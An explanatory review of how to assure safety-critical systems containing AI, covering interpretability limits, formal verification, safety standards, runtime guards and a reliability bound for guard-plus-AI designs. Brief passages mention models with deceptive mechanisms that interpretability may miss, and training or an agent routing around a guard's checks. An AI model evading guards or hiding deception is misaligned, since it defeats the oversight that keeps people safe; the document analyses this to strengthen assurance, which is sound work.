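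In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's language models. They trained a second network to rewrite the activity in a middle layer as a combination of "features" from a set of up to 34 million. Many features matched something people could recognise, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or an error in computer code. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a time, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the layer's activity. This is a remarkable simplification, but it left out up to 35% of the variation. The percentage also covers only one layer, and is a poor guide to how much of the model's behaviour anyone can explain.

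A year later, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced chains of such features in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before it answered Austin. When the researchers replaced those features with the ones for California, the model answered Sacramento, which is strong evidence that it used the state as an intermediate step. But they reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each success also explained only one prompt, whereas verification needs an explanation that holds for every prompt in some large class.

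Even if researchers could fully explain 99% of a model's answers and show that all of those were safe, the other 1% would still be 10,000 times larger than a tolerable failure rate of one in a million. The explanations would help only if researchers also had some evidence that the unexplained answers were safe.

Neel Nanda leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. In a May 2025 essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he argued that neither interpretability nor the study of outputs alone was on course to give highly reliable safeguards for very capable systems. One difficulty is that it is harder to show that a model has no deceptive mechanism than to find one, since a method that misses part of what happens inside the model may miss the part that matters. His conclusion is close to the one Bloomfield and Rushby draw from engineering practice, but he still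 considers interpretability worth pursuing as one layer of protection among several.

Assurance may not require a complete understanding of the model. Engineers do not need to explain everything a flight computer does, as long as they know why a particular safety property holds. If a dangerous behaviour depended on a small, identifiable part of a model, and researchers could show that nothing else in the model could produce it, a partial explanation might support high prior confidence about that behaviour. The experiment with Texas and California shows that researchers can find a part of a model that affects its answer, but it does not show that the model has no other way to reach the same answer.

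### What can mathematicians prove about a network?

Formal verification uses a computer program to try to prove that a statement about the network holds for every input in some range. The program treats the network as a mathematical function, so it does not need a readable explanation of how the network works. A successful proof covers inputs that nobody has tested, which sampling cannot do.

Reluplex, a verification program that Katz, Barrett and colleagues described in 2017, was an early success. They applied it to 45 small networks for an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 internal units and took five numbers as input, including the distance, direction and speed of the other aircraft. One property they checked was that, over a defined range of distances and speeds, the network would not treat the situation as clear of conflict when the other aircraft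 was directly ahead and approaching. This is the kind of safety property that step 7 requires.

It helped that the networks were small and that an engineer could describe their inputs numerically, for example by writing "directly ahead" as a range of angles. Nobody can write "a photograph of a runway centreline in the rain" as a range of pixel values, so for networks that process images, researchers usually prove local robustness instead. This means showing that no sufficiently small change to one particular image would alter the network's answer. Later programs have done this for networks with millions of parameters.

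Such guarantees tend to cover only very small changes to the input. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) had a classifier label many noisy copies of an image and took the most common answer. The resulting guarantee is statistical rather than a strict proof, but the method works on large networks. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, it guaranteed a correct answer for 49% of images against any change smaller than 0.5, measured as a distance between lists of pixel values from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over an image of the usual size, a change of 0.5 alters each value by about a third of one step on a 256-step brightness scale.

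Bloomfield and Rushby object that guaranteed robustness had not scaled to something like a self-driving car's object detector, and that robustness is the wrong property because the car needs to perceive its surroundings accurately. A detector that consistently mistakes a pedestrian for a traffic cone is robust but dangerous. They mention work that verifies some aspects of perception, notably lane detection, but engineers can also solve that problem without machine learning.

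Interpretability and proof can help each other, at least on a very small scale. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained tiny one-layer language-model-style networks to pick the largest number from a short list, then proved lower limits on how often the networks were right. Understanding how a network worked made the proofs much shorter, because they did not have to check every possible list. But the small pieces of behaviour left unexplained added up and weakened the guarantees, and a frontier model has far more of them. There is also no agreed mathematical statement of what counts as good advice from such a model, so a larger and faster verification program would still lack a claim to prove. Proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" would have people write such statements, but Bloomfield and Rushby regard these proposals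 as speculative.

### Are language models "model-free"?

Bloomfield and Rushby also question whether a language model contains anything an engineer could usefully inspect. They use "world model" to mean a representation of the relevant part of the world that lets a system predict what will happen. A self-driving car, for example, needs a record of where other road users are and some physics to predict where they will go. They write that a language model has no explicit world model, so its utterances are "model-free" and match the world only by statistical association. They therefore expect it to fail frequently.

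Experiments contradict the strongest reading of this claim. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a small network of the same general type on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. They could still read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the new position, which shows that it had learned a representation of the board and was using it.

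Learned world models can also be badly wrong in ways that ordinary tests do not reveal. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks almost always proposed legal turns, so a tester who checked only normal journeys would have thought they had learned the city's layout. But the map implied by their directions contained streets that do not exist and physically could not, and the networks performed worse when the researchers forced detours on them.

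Bloomfield and Rushby call language models model-free, but soon soften the claim by saying it is plausible that implicit models emerge in training, since human speech reflects the speakers' models of the world. They cite research that found features for recognisable concepts inside language models, and more recent work that found significant differences between human concepts and those of the models. The defensible part of their claim is that nobody can review the implicit models. An engineer can check the equations that a car uses to predict braking distances, but a map of Manhattan spread across millions of parameters is much harder to correct.

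This weaker claim is enough for the argument about assurance, but not for their further suggestion that language models' flaws are inevitable and can't be fixed without building in a world model that people can assure. If a model already contains a partly accurate world model, researchers may be able to find and repair some of its errors. The Othello experiment is a small example of how that might begin. Researchers changed the network's internal representation of the board, and its predicted moves changed to match.

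### Standards for learned components in a fixed setting

Many engineers claim some assurance for learned components that have a fixed job. Asaadi and colleagues estimate how the error in their taxiing network's distance reading is distributed, without trying to explain the network itself. They use Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that treats the error as an unknown function and calculates how uncertain the estimate is at each point. They then link the accuracy of the reading to a claim about the aircraft, such as the probability that it stays within the permitted distance of the centreline. They agree that safety is mostly a property of the whole system, but point out that parts for civil aircraft already have to meet their own minimum performance standards. A claim about a component can therefore be useful even if it isn't a claim that the component is safe.

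Researchers at the University of York developed the best-known general procedure, Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) reproduces a version that begins with the safety requirements that system engineers assign to the learned component. Developers turn these into measurable requirements for performance and robustness. They then argue that their data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, that they chose a suitable type of model and trained it properly, and that the finished model meets the requirements. Someone independent of the development team must verify the model.

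The European Union Aviation Safety Agency calls its approach "learning assurance". In its 2024 concept paper, the agency adds steps for managing data and training to the traditional aviation process, and expects applicants to define the conditions in which the component will operate. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report from two international standards bodies, sorts AI technologies into three classes for use in safety functions. Existing safety standards can handle Class I technology. They cannot fully handle Class II technology, but engineers can identify additional methods that would give it the properties it needs. For Class III, engineers cannot identify a sufficient set of methods. The standards bodies intend to turn this guidance into requirements in a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

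These methods supply some prior confidence. A well-chosen data set and an independent check are reasons to expect fewer faults, and an assessor can weigh them along with the test results. But they do not explain why the network will be right on an image unlike any in the data, so they fall short of the understanding that Bloomfield and Rushby require for aircraft-level assurance. For less dangerous applications, Bloomfield and Rushby accept that statistically valid testing could make an adequate case if its assumptions are justified. Their disagreement with these standards is therefore mostly about how much confidence the evidence justifies.

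A general-purpose model cannot satisfy the conditions that these methods start from, as the comparison with the taxiing network shows.

| What the methods need | Taxiing network | General-purpose language model |
|---|---|---|
| A safety requirement assigned by system engineers | Keep the distance error small enough for the aircraft to stay near the centreline | None until someone builds a system around the model |
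| A defined operating environment | Named airports, weather and lighting | Any setting in which someone uses text |
| Data that represent that environment | Images from those runways | No single population of requests to represent |
| A measure of correctness | Measured distance from the line | No settled standard for most open-ended answers |

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026), a preprint about policing, explains the last row. A team that builds a tool for one purpose has to define the task, collect labelled examples and measure errors, and that work also produces much of the safety evidence. For instance, a program that predicts reoffending has an error rate, which auditors can compare between ethnic groups. If a police force instead asks a language model to write a risk assessment, it gets several paragraphs of prose, which can mislead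 by leaving out something important even if every fact in them is correct. Even in programming, where automatic tests can check the output, code that passed its tests was often unfit for use in a 2025 study by Rein that the preprint cites.

They also warn that a specialised product can look like a narrow tool when the model inside is as general as before. A police force might buy a "witness statement summariser" that has none of the safety evidence that developing a purpose-built summariser would have produced. Choosing a single use therefore does not by itself make assurance easy. The deployer can define the task, but still has to collect the data, decide what a good summary is and measure the errors. If deployment takes only an afternoon of writing instructions, the deployer will be strongly tempted to skip that work.

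### Safety as a property of the setting

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe the problem of generality in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. Trying to make a model that nobody can misuse, they write, "is like trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things". They think the assumption that safety is a property of the model is so widespread that people rarely state it. In their view, it lies behind heavy spending on red-teaming, attempts to repair fragile alignment methods, and the search for an amount of training computation above which a model becomes dangerous.

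They argue that a model cannot reliably distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from that of someone trying to steal passwords, since the same text would serve both. Bloomfield and Rushby make the same point about a request to rewrite a passage, which may come from someone improving their English or from someone hiding plagiarism. More training cannot reliably resolve such cases, because the request does not show the sender's purpose.

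The argument is weaker where the content is dangerous in almost any hands. Few people have an innocent use for complete instructions for making a nerve agent, and a model that refuses to give them reduces the risk in most settings where someone might deploy it. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply to the argument, accepts that many protections belong in the surrounding system but argues that some make sense at the level of the model, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. This is a good answer to the slogan, but it concerns where to put protections rather than how to show that they are reliable. A refusal that usually works may be worth having even if nobody can show how often it will fail.

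McDermid and colleagues call the two kinds of work upstream and downstream safety. Upstream safety is what AI developers do when they test and adjust a general model before anyone knows how it will be used. Downstream safety is traditional engineering, which examines a product in its setting. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on how hard it can press against frail people who may move unpredictably. In a factory, the same robot may mainly need a reliable way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff approach.

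Engineers have already tried to assure components without knowing where they will be used. The main safety standard for car electronics, ISO 26262, allows a "safety element out of context", which its manufacturer analyses independently of any particular car. McDermid and colleagues report from experience that this is difficult even for an electric motor. A car may have one motor per wheel, one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or motors only at the back. The manufacturer has to analyse every arrangement, which takes more work than analysing one actual design. A language model can be built into other systems in an unlimited number of ways.

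McDermid and colleagues nonetheless think that upstream work could help downstream engineers. Developers have identified general ways in which models go wrong, such as distributional shift, where a model meets conditions unlike those in its training. An engineer can turn this into specific questions about a car that learned to drive in France and will now drive in Germany. Do the two countries have different road signs? Do signs that look the same mean the same thing, and are they the same size, so that the car can recognise them from the same distance? McDermid and colleagues describe this approach as speculative and in need of research.

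It also suggests an answer to a question that Bloomfield and Rushby leave open: which general claims by a model's developer would be most valuable to those who build applications. A detailed record of the conditions in which the model tends to invent facts, drop a negation or lose track of a long document would give a hospital's engineers a starting point for their hazard analysis, whereas a statement that the model is safe would be of little use to them. They would still need verification, because they could not learn from the record how often an unlisted failure will occur.

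### Can capability thresholds replace hazard analysis?

Developers of frontier models deal with the unknown setting differently. Their safety frameworks list a few dangerous abilities and set levels at which stronger protections apply. The 2024 version of Google DeepMind's framework, as McDermid and colleagues describe it, covered autonomy, biological threats, cyberattacks and the acceleration of AI research. OpenAI's covered a similar range. Evaluators can test for such abilities without knowing who will use the model or for what.

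McDermid and colleagues say that these thresholds are neither hazards nor failure modes in the engineering sense. A model that can acquire computing resources and run more copies of itself might use them to draw pictures of cats, look for signs of cancer or do damage. They compare the thresholds to what aviation engineers call particular risks, such as an engine that bursts and cuts the aircraft's fuel, power and hydraulic lines. Engineers consider such events separately because they can affect so many parts of the system, but they still have to trace the effects on a given aircraft.

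Starting with extreme cases has a respectable precedent in nuclear engineering. Engineers cannot list everything that might happen to a power station, so they choose "design basis events", such as the largest credible tsunami, and design the station to withstand them. Bloomfield and Rushby recognise the same strategy in the commitments AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, which concentrated on worst-case risks. If evaluators could use a capability threshold to show that a model is unable to help anyone make a biological weapon, they would rule out that danger from the model in every setting at once, which hazard analysis of individual applications cannot do.

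The strategy works for tsunamis because a wall that holds back the largest wave also holds back the smaller ones. Dangerous capabilities are not ordered in this way. A model that is useless to a bioweapons programme may still recommend the wrong dose of a medicine, and testing for the first danger does not reveal the second. Bloomfield and Rushby complain that the Seoul commitments contain no explanation of how the hazards were chosen, when other studies had identified quite different ones in healthcare, law and education. They add that a minor harm can become intolerable when a widely used model repeats it on a vast scale. They doubt that anyone could list enough extreme events to cover all the ways AI might cause harm.

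Showing that a model lacks an ability is also difficult. The argument rests largely on experts' failed attempts to draw the ability out, and McDermid and colleagues question how strong it can be when nobody can see and understand the whole model. Opacity is therefore a problem even in the one case where the thresholds seemed to make context unnecessary.

Once a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer has to find out how that capability could lead to harm. For a biological threshold, this means asking who could get access to the model, what it would let them do that they can't do already, which later steps would still stop them, and where another barrier would help most. These questions belong to steps 3 to 5, and the answers depend on how people will deploy the model.

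## How can a system be assured when its main component cannot?

Bloomfield and Rushby would have a guard check a safety property while the system runs, which is called runtime verification, instead of verifying the learned model itself. This is easier because the guard only has to check the circumstances that actually arise, while verifying the model would have to cover every circumstance it might meet. The model can stay opaque, provided that engineers can assure the guard, that the guard can detect the danger in time, and that there is a safe action for it to take.

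### A safe region, simple sensors and an override

The design starts from a region of operation in which the system stays safe, whatever task its main component is performing. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* calls this a viability domain. Engineers then look for a few external measurements that show whether the system is still inside the region. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to monitoring an animal's health through its temperature, breathing and heart rate. Finally, engineers build a guard that compares the measurements with the region's limits and overrides the main component when necessary.

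The approach suits tasks where a good answer is hard to produce but easy to check. One example is an AI-controlled unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a specified block of airspace, or geofence. Planning an efficient route may take a sophisticated model, but a conventional navigation system can detect when the aircraft is near the boundary, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back.

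Suppose the aircraft is a drone that flies at up to 20 metres per second. The guard takes up to one second to react and can then slow the drone by 5 metres per second every second. At top speed, the drone covers 20 metres during the delay and 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres while braking. If the measured position may be off by 5 metres, the guard has to intervene 65 metres before the boundary, plus an allowance for wind. These figures come from physics and tests of conventional parts, and do not depend on how the AI chose its route.

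Engineers still have to assure the position sensor, the calculation and the override, and show that the AI cannot move the boundary or switch the guard off. This is far less work than assuring the AI. The difference matters because, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, assuring a flight system at the most critical level typically costs more than developing it.

The fence protects against only one hazard. Inside it, the drone can still hit another aircraft or drop its load on someone, so engineers need other protections too. In their 2021 templates, Bloomfield and colleagues therefore ask for a separate justification that the guards are sufficient in combination. Engineers can sometimes also change the plan to make a simple guard possible. For example, running an autonomous shuttle bus on an isolated track, instead of a road shared with pedestrians, removes the need for sophisticated perception.

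Nuclear power stations usually have three layers of this kind. A control system runs the plant efficiently and safely. If the plant drifts towards its safety limits, a limitation system brings it back while keeping it running. If the plant exceeds those limits, a shutdown system stops the reactor. Bloomfield and Rushby say that only the shutdown system guarantees the required level of safety. The limitation system almost certainly reduces the number of shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

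All three systems use conventional software, but the same reasoning would apply if a learned model ran the plant. The model's quality would still matter, because the frequency of accidents depends on how often the shutdown system is needed and how often it then fails. A model that kept pushing the plant to its limits would offset some of the safety that the shutdown system provides.

The arrangement also depends on the system having a safe state to enter. A train can stop, and a drone can hover or land. A reactor can shut down, although Bloomfield and Rushby note that this can be complex and involve both automation and expert operators. An airliner in flight has no such state, so its guards usually raise an alarm and leave another system to take over the lost function.

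### Multiplying the model's figure by the guard's

The mathematics of the assured guard came out of a dispute about Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. A co-author of the proof described below helped assess the station's protection system in the early 1990s. The primary protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim plausibly that it had no faults. Assessors instead required it to fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands, meaning occasions when the reactor has to shut down. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler, and either system could shut down the reactor on its own.

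Unless two components fail independently, multiplying their failure rates does not give the rate at which both fail. Suppose that 1% of demands are difficult, and that each component fails on one in ten of those and never on the rest. Each then fails on one demand in 1,000, and multiplying the rates would give a joint failure on one demand in a million. But because both face the same difficult demands, both will fail on one demand in 10,000, or 100 times the predicted rate, even if they fail independently within that 1%.

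Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, avoided this problem by using a different kind of figure for the simple system. They call a component perfect if it would never fail in a way that violates the critical safety properties, however long it ran. It may have other flaws. Let q be the probability that the primary fails on a randomly chosen demand, and let g be the probability that the guard is imperfect. The whole system can fail only if the primary fails and the guard is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then make the most pessimistic assumption available, that an imperfect guard fails every time the primary does. This gives:

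probability that the system fails on a random demand ≤ q × g

The multiplication is valid because imperfection is a fixed property of the guard, while failure occurs on particular demands. Knowing that the guard has a fault somewhere does not help an assessor predict whether the primary will fail on the next random demand. The result holds however often the two components fail together, because the pessimistic assumption already allows for this.

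If the AI would take the drone outside its fence on one flight in 1,000, and the chance that the guard is imperfect is one in 10,000, the bound is one escape in 10 million flights. This is an average over two possibilities. There is a 9,999 in 10,000 chance that the guard is perfect and no drone ever escapes. Otherwise, drones may escape on up to one flight in 1,000, or 10,000 times in 10 million flights. The chance of ever seeing an escape is therefore at most one in 10,000, however many flights there are. An operator who sees one should stop relying on the guard, because it must be imperfect.

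With this bound, assessors can also use test results that would be too weak by themselves. The AI needs a figure of only one in 1,000, which developers can support with a few thousand failure-free trials. Littlewood and Rushby cite a later result by Littlewood and Povyakalo, which they summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". This means that an assessor who is 95% confident in each of the two figures can be at least 90% confident in their product.

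### Where the guard's figure comes from

Littlewood and Rushby think values of g between one in 100 and one in 10,000 are credible for a very simple guard that engineers have thoroughly analysed, so the drone example is at the optimistic end. The best evidence that a guard is perfect is a mathematical proof that it meets a correct statement of the safety properties. Engineers can also generate the guard automatically from a formal statement of those properties. A single failure in testing disproves the claim of perfection, and engineers then have to replace the guard.

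The record of similar earlier products can also help assessors estimate g, and *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* examines how. This approach is more promising for guards than for language models, since a manufacturer may have built many similar guards and run them for years.

The product does not account for causes that affect both components. If the engineers misunderstood what the system had to do, the primary and the guard may both be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for such common causes, making the bound roughly C + q × g. They suggest a conservative value of one in 100,000 for C, in line with a limit British nuclear assessors apply. In the drone example, this would raise the bound from one in 10 million to about one in 100,000, and improving the guard would hardly lower it.

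Doubts about the two figures may also be linked. An assessor who sees the primary fail in testing may wonder whether the same developers understood the guard's requirements. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, point out that the product bound does not remove this dependence between beliefs. Littlewood and Rushby's term C is one way to allow for it.

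A drone's guard differs slightly from a reactor's second protection system because the AI flies the drone continuously and the guard only monitors it. Littlewood and Rushby show that much the same formula holds for this arrangement, with the AI's failure rate in place of q. They replace C with a term for faults in equipment that both components share, which is easier to reduce. For example, if the AI and the guard use the same satellite receiver, both can act on the same wrong position, so the guard should have its own receiver.

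### Failures that someone or something selects

Littlewood and Rushby's proof concerns randomly chosen demands. Written out in full, the bound is the probability that the primary fails given that the guard is imperfect, multiplied by g. For random demands the first factor is simply q. But suppose an attacker finds a fault in the guard and sends the AI only the instructions that exploit it. The AI may then fail on every one of those occasions, so the first factor can rise to 1:

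probability that the system fails on a selected demand ≤ 1 × g = g

In the drone example, the bound rises from one in 10 million to one in 10,000. The AI's good record in ordinary use no longer lowers the bound, because the attacker has chosen the cases in which the AI fails. The probability of a common cause still has to be added, and an attacker may be able to produce one too, for example by broadcasting false satellite signals that mislead every receiver on the drone.

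Training can select for behavior that gets past the guard even when there is no attacker. For example, developers might train the AI with the guard in place and reward it for finishing deliveries quickly. If the guard checks the drone's position only once a second, and a shortcut crosses the corner of a forbidden area in half a second, training may reinforce the shortcut because the guard never interrupts it. This can happen without the AI intending to evade the guard. A language-model agent that can read about its own restrictions and plan around them is a harder case.

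A low value of g is still useful under selection, because a perfect guard has no gaps to exploit, but the evidence for it has to be stronger. A guard that has run for ten years without failing may have a fault that ordinary use never triggered, and an attacker could find it in a week. A proof that covers every possible input does not have this weakness. Engineers who expect selection should therefore rely more on analysis of a guard's design than on its operating record, and they should set the safety target as if the model contributed nothing.

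### False alarms and badly chosen limits

A guard can also cause harm by intervening when it should not. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor on the aircraft treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of a failed data connection, because such a roll was considered physically implausible. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the monitor triggered an automatic reset that blanked the pilots' main instrument displays for a while during the recovery.

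Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor did exactly what its designers had specified. The outcome would have been the same even if its figure for g had been zero. The monitor checked the wrong property, because a high roll rate is a poor sign of a failed data connection when an aircraft is out of control. Engineers have to catch this kind of error in hazard analysis and requirements validation, since no proof about the monitor's software would have revealed it.

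Trying to prevent false alarms can cause a system to miss real ones. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate component monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both of the main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks instead, which could have triggered an alarm much earlier and would seldom do so by mistake. More generally, they recommend taking the properties to check from the system's safety case instead of its detailed software requirements.

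How reliable a guard must be in this respect depends on how much harm its intervention could do. If the fuel alarm sounds unnecessarily, the pilots work through a checklist, so a modest level of assurance is enough. An unnecessary reset of the instruments during an emergency could destroy the aircraft, and Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a guard was probably the wrong solution in that case.

### Eight ways to arrange the parts

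Bloomfield and Rushby set out eight architectures for systems such as self-driving cars. In all of them, the part of the AI that handles perception builds what they call a local model, a record of the road, the other vehicles and the pedestrians around the car. Another part uses the local model to decide what to do. The architectures differ in how they build the local model and in what checks the AI's decisions.

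| No. | Who builds the local model | Guard on the AI's decisions | Assured backup guard | Can engineers assure the whole? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One AI system | None | None | No |
| 2 | One AI system | None | One | Yes |
| 3 | One AI system | Uses the same local model | None | No |
| 4 | One AI system | Uses the same local model | One | Yes |
| 5 | Two different AI systems, with a model each | Uses the second model | None | No |
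| 6 | Two different AI systems, sharing one model | Uses the shared model | None | Weakly |
| 7 | Two different AI systems, sharing one model | Uses the shared model | One | Yes |
| 8 | Two different AI systems, sharing one model | Uses the shared model | Several, for different conditions | Yes |

The last column follows almost entirely from the one before it. Engineers can assure the whole system when it has a backup guard that uses no AI, even to perceive its surroundings. The geofenced drone is an example of the second architecture. A "yes" applies only to the hazards that the backup can detect and handle, so engineers must also justify its coverage and show that its interventions are acceptable, according to Bloomfield and Rushby.

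Engineers may be able to prove that the conventional guard in the third architecture applies its rules correctly. But the guard applies them to a local model that the AI has built. If the AI fails to detect a pedestrian, the guard will apply its rules correctly and still calculate that the road is clear. Using a second AI system for perception, as in the fifth and sixth architectures, probably helps, but nobody can show that the two systems will not miss the same pedestrian.

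For a car, a backup that uses no AI has to be crude. It might brake when radar detects an obstacle ahead. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association, which found that existing emergency braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and not at all effective against side collisions at junctions. They also cite a study that needed 37 categories to classify 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers. However, they mention the counterargument that a guard need not recognise every cause of an accident, because only a few responses are useful in the last second, mainly braking and swerving.

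Additional layers make a crude backup more tolerable. Suppose the main system identifies an object in the road as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The backup cannot identify the box, so it brakes hard when the car gets close. The fourth, seventh and eighth architectures add another guard between the main system and the backup. This guard also treats the box as an unknown obstruction, but it detects the box earlier and can change lanes. The passengers avoid an emergency stop, and the safety argument still depends only on the backup.

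The layers have to suit one another. If the main system plans a manoeuvre that is safe but close to the backup's limits, the backup may stop the car unnecessarily, so the main system has to account for the backup's behaviour. The eighth architecture is meant to reduce unnecessary interventions by using several backups, each designed for a narrow set of conditions. One might use a radar and a brake in heavy traffic, while another could use a camera with conventional image processing to look further ahead on a motorway and slow the car. Engineers also have to assure the selector that switches between the backups.

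### Precedents in conventional engineering

Engineers worked this way before they had to deal with learned models. Companies often want to use commercial off-the-shelf software in critical systems, although they may know little about how it was written. The industry also speaks of "software of uncertain pedigree", such as software in a car that was written without the usual safety process. Bloomfield and Rushby say their approach to AI is very similar to the methods that engineers developed for such software several years ago. A software supplier could in principle explain its code, while the developer of a large learned model cannot, but in both cases engineers limit how much the safety argument depends on the component.

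Lui Sha's Simplex architecture, described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), applies the idea to control systems. A complex controller runs the system as long as a simple, well-understood controller could still recover it. Switching logic hands control to the simple controller before recovery becomes impossible. The 65-metre margin in the drone example works the same way, because the guard has to act while it can still stop the drone in time.

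Aviation guidelines include similar arrangements. According to Littlewood and Rushby, one recommended way to reach Level A, the highest level of assurance, is to combine an operational component at Level C with a monitor at Level A. In 2017 the standards body ASTM published F3269, which describes methods for keeping an unmanned aircraft's flight behaviour within safe bounds when the aircraft contains complex functions. Bloomfield and Rushby cite this standard as an endorsement of guarding AI with conventional components.

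*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes the same structure for physical systems that include large general-purpose models. Every action would have to pass through a boundary based on Simplex before it reached the physical system. The decision to let an action through would draw on evidence from the system's design, testing and verification, not only on a confidence score or a detector of unusual behaviour. The paper is a research agenda, so it is evidence that the idea remains influential, but not that it works for such models.

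*Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of AI agents, reports that most papers on monitoring specify local safeguards without connecting them to requirements, simulations and records that an auditor could use. It concludes that runtime assurance is necessary but cannot replace this other evidence. The A300 accident supports that conclusion, because the monitor worked as specified and still made the emergency worse.

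### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes the most ambitious version of the idea, in which three components together provide quantitative guarantees about an AI system's behaviour. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a formal safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. For an AI that runs a chemical plant, the world model might describe the reactions and equipment, and the specification might limit the probability that the pressure exceeds a certain value.

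Like an assured guard, this approach allows the AI to remain opaque, because the verifier can check the AI's behaviour or proposed actions without explaining how it arrived at them. But even a valid proof guarantees very little about the world if the world model is inaccurate, and this model has to cover much more than the guard's does. The drone's guard needs only positions, speeds and braking distances. A guarantee about an AI that gives medical advice would need a model of how patients react to what they read, and nobody has a validated one.

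Bloomfield and Rushby find three of the eight steps in the proposal and in an associated programme, Safeguarded AI, from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA): describing the environment, setting safety requirements and verification. They accept that the proposal may include the other five implicitly, but object that hazard analysis, requirements validation and the overall assurance case need explicit attention, because these are the most important and difficult steps and the most likely to go wrong.

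This is a good objection to treating a successful proof as the end of the work. If nobody has thought of a hazard, it will be missing from the specification, and the verifier will approve behaviour that causes it. The objection is weaker against the research itself, because supporters could add the missing steps without giving up any of the three components. A detailed world model might also help engineers find hazards by letting them simulate what could go wrong. The harder question is whether anyone can build and validate such models outside well-understood physical systems.

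### What Bloomfield and Rushby recommend

For physical systems and others with a specific function, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the fourth, seventh and eighth architectures, listed from least to most attractive. All three include an assured backup guard. Engineers can adapt these designs to general-purpose systems, but with less assurance, because the hazards are less well defined and perception is harder.

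They also recommend monitoring for early signs of trouble. A car's main safety claim might be that it will not hit pedestrians, and a lesser claim that it stays at least one metre away from them. Violating the lesser claim does no harm by itself, but if one car does it often, its sensors may be dirty or faulty. If the whole fleet does it more often than expected, the design or the safety case may be flawed. Tracking these violations gives engineers a chance to correct a problem before the backup guard has to intervene.

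Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that AI developers provide interfaces that let engineers integrate a model into an assured system. They want researchers to improve methods of hazard analysis for AI, strengthen assurance for perception, and develop layered architectures further. They doubt that guards alone can fully protect an AI system in a complex environment, and they call for concrete examples of layered architectures that researchers can evaluate in theory and in practice.

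## What happens when the guard also depends on AI?

A drone's guard can check whether the drone is inside its geofence without AI, but no simple sensor can detect whether a shape in the road is a person, whether a message is a threat or whether a customer intends fraud. Where safety depends on facts like these, the guard needs a learned component to establish them. Engineers then cannot assure the guard, for the same reasons they cannot assure the system it guards.

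### A correct check on a wrong picture

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the problem with a March 2018 accident in Arizona, in which an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed how the software classified her from then on.

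| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
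| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been. Without that record, it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road, so it treated her as stationary or predicted that she would follow a lane.

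Suppose an assured guard had checked the car's plan against this picture 3.9 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 74 metres away and travelling at 45 miles per hour. The picture showed a vehicle keeping to the next lane, so the guard would have correctly calculated from it that the car could carry on, even if the guard's software had been mathematically proved. In reality the car needed to brake, and it could have stopped in a little over 40 metres even within Uber's limits on its braking.

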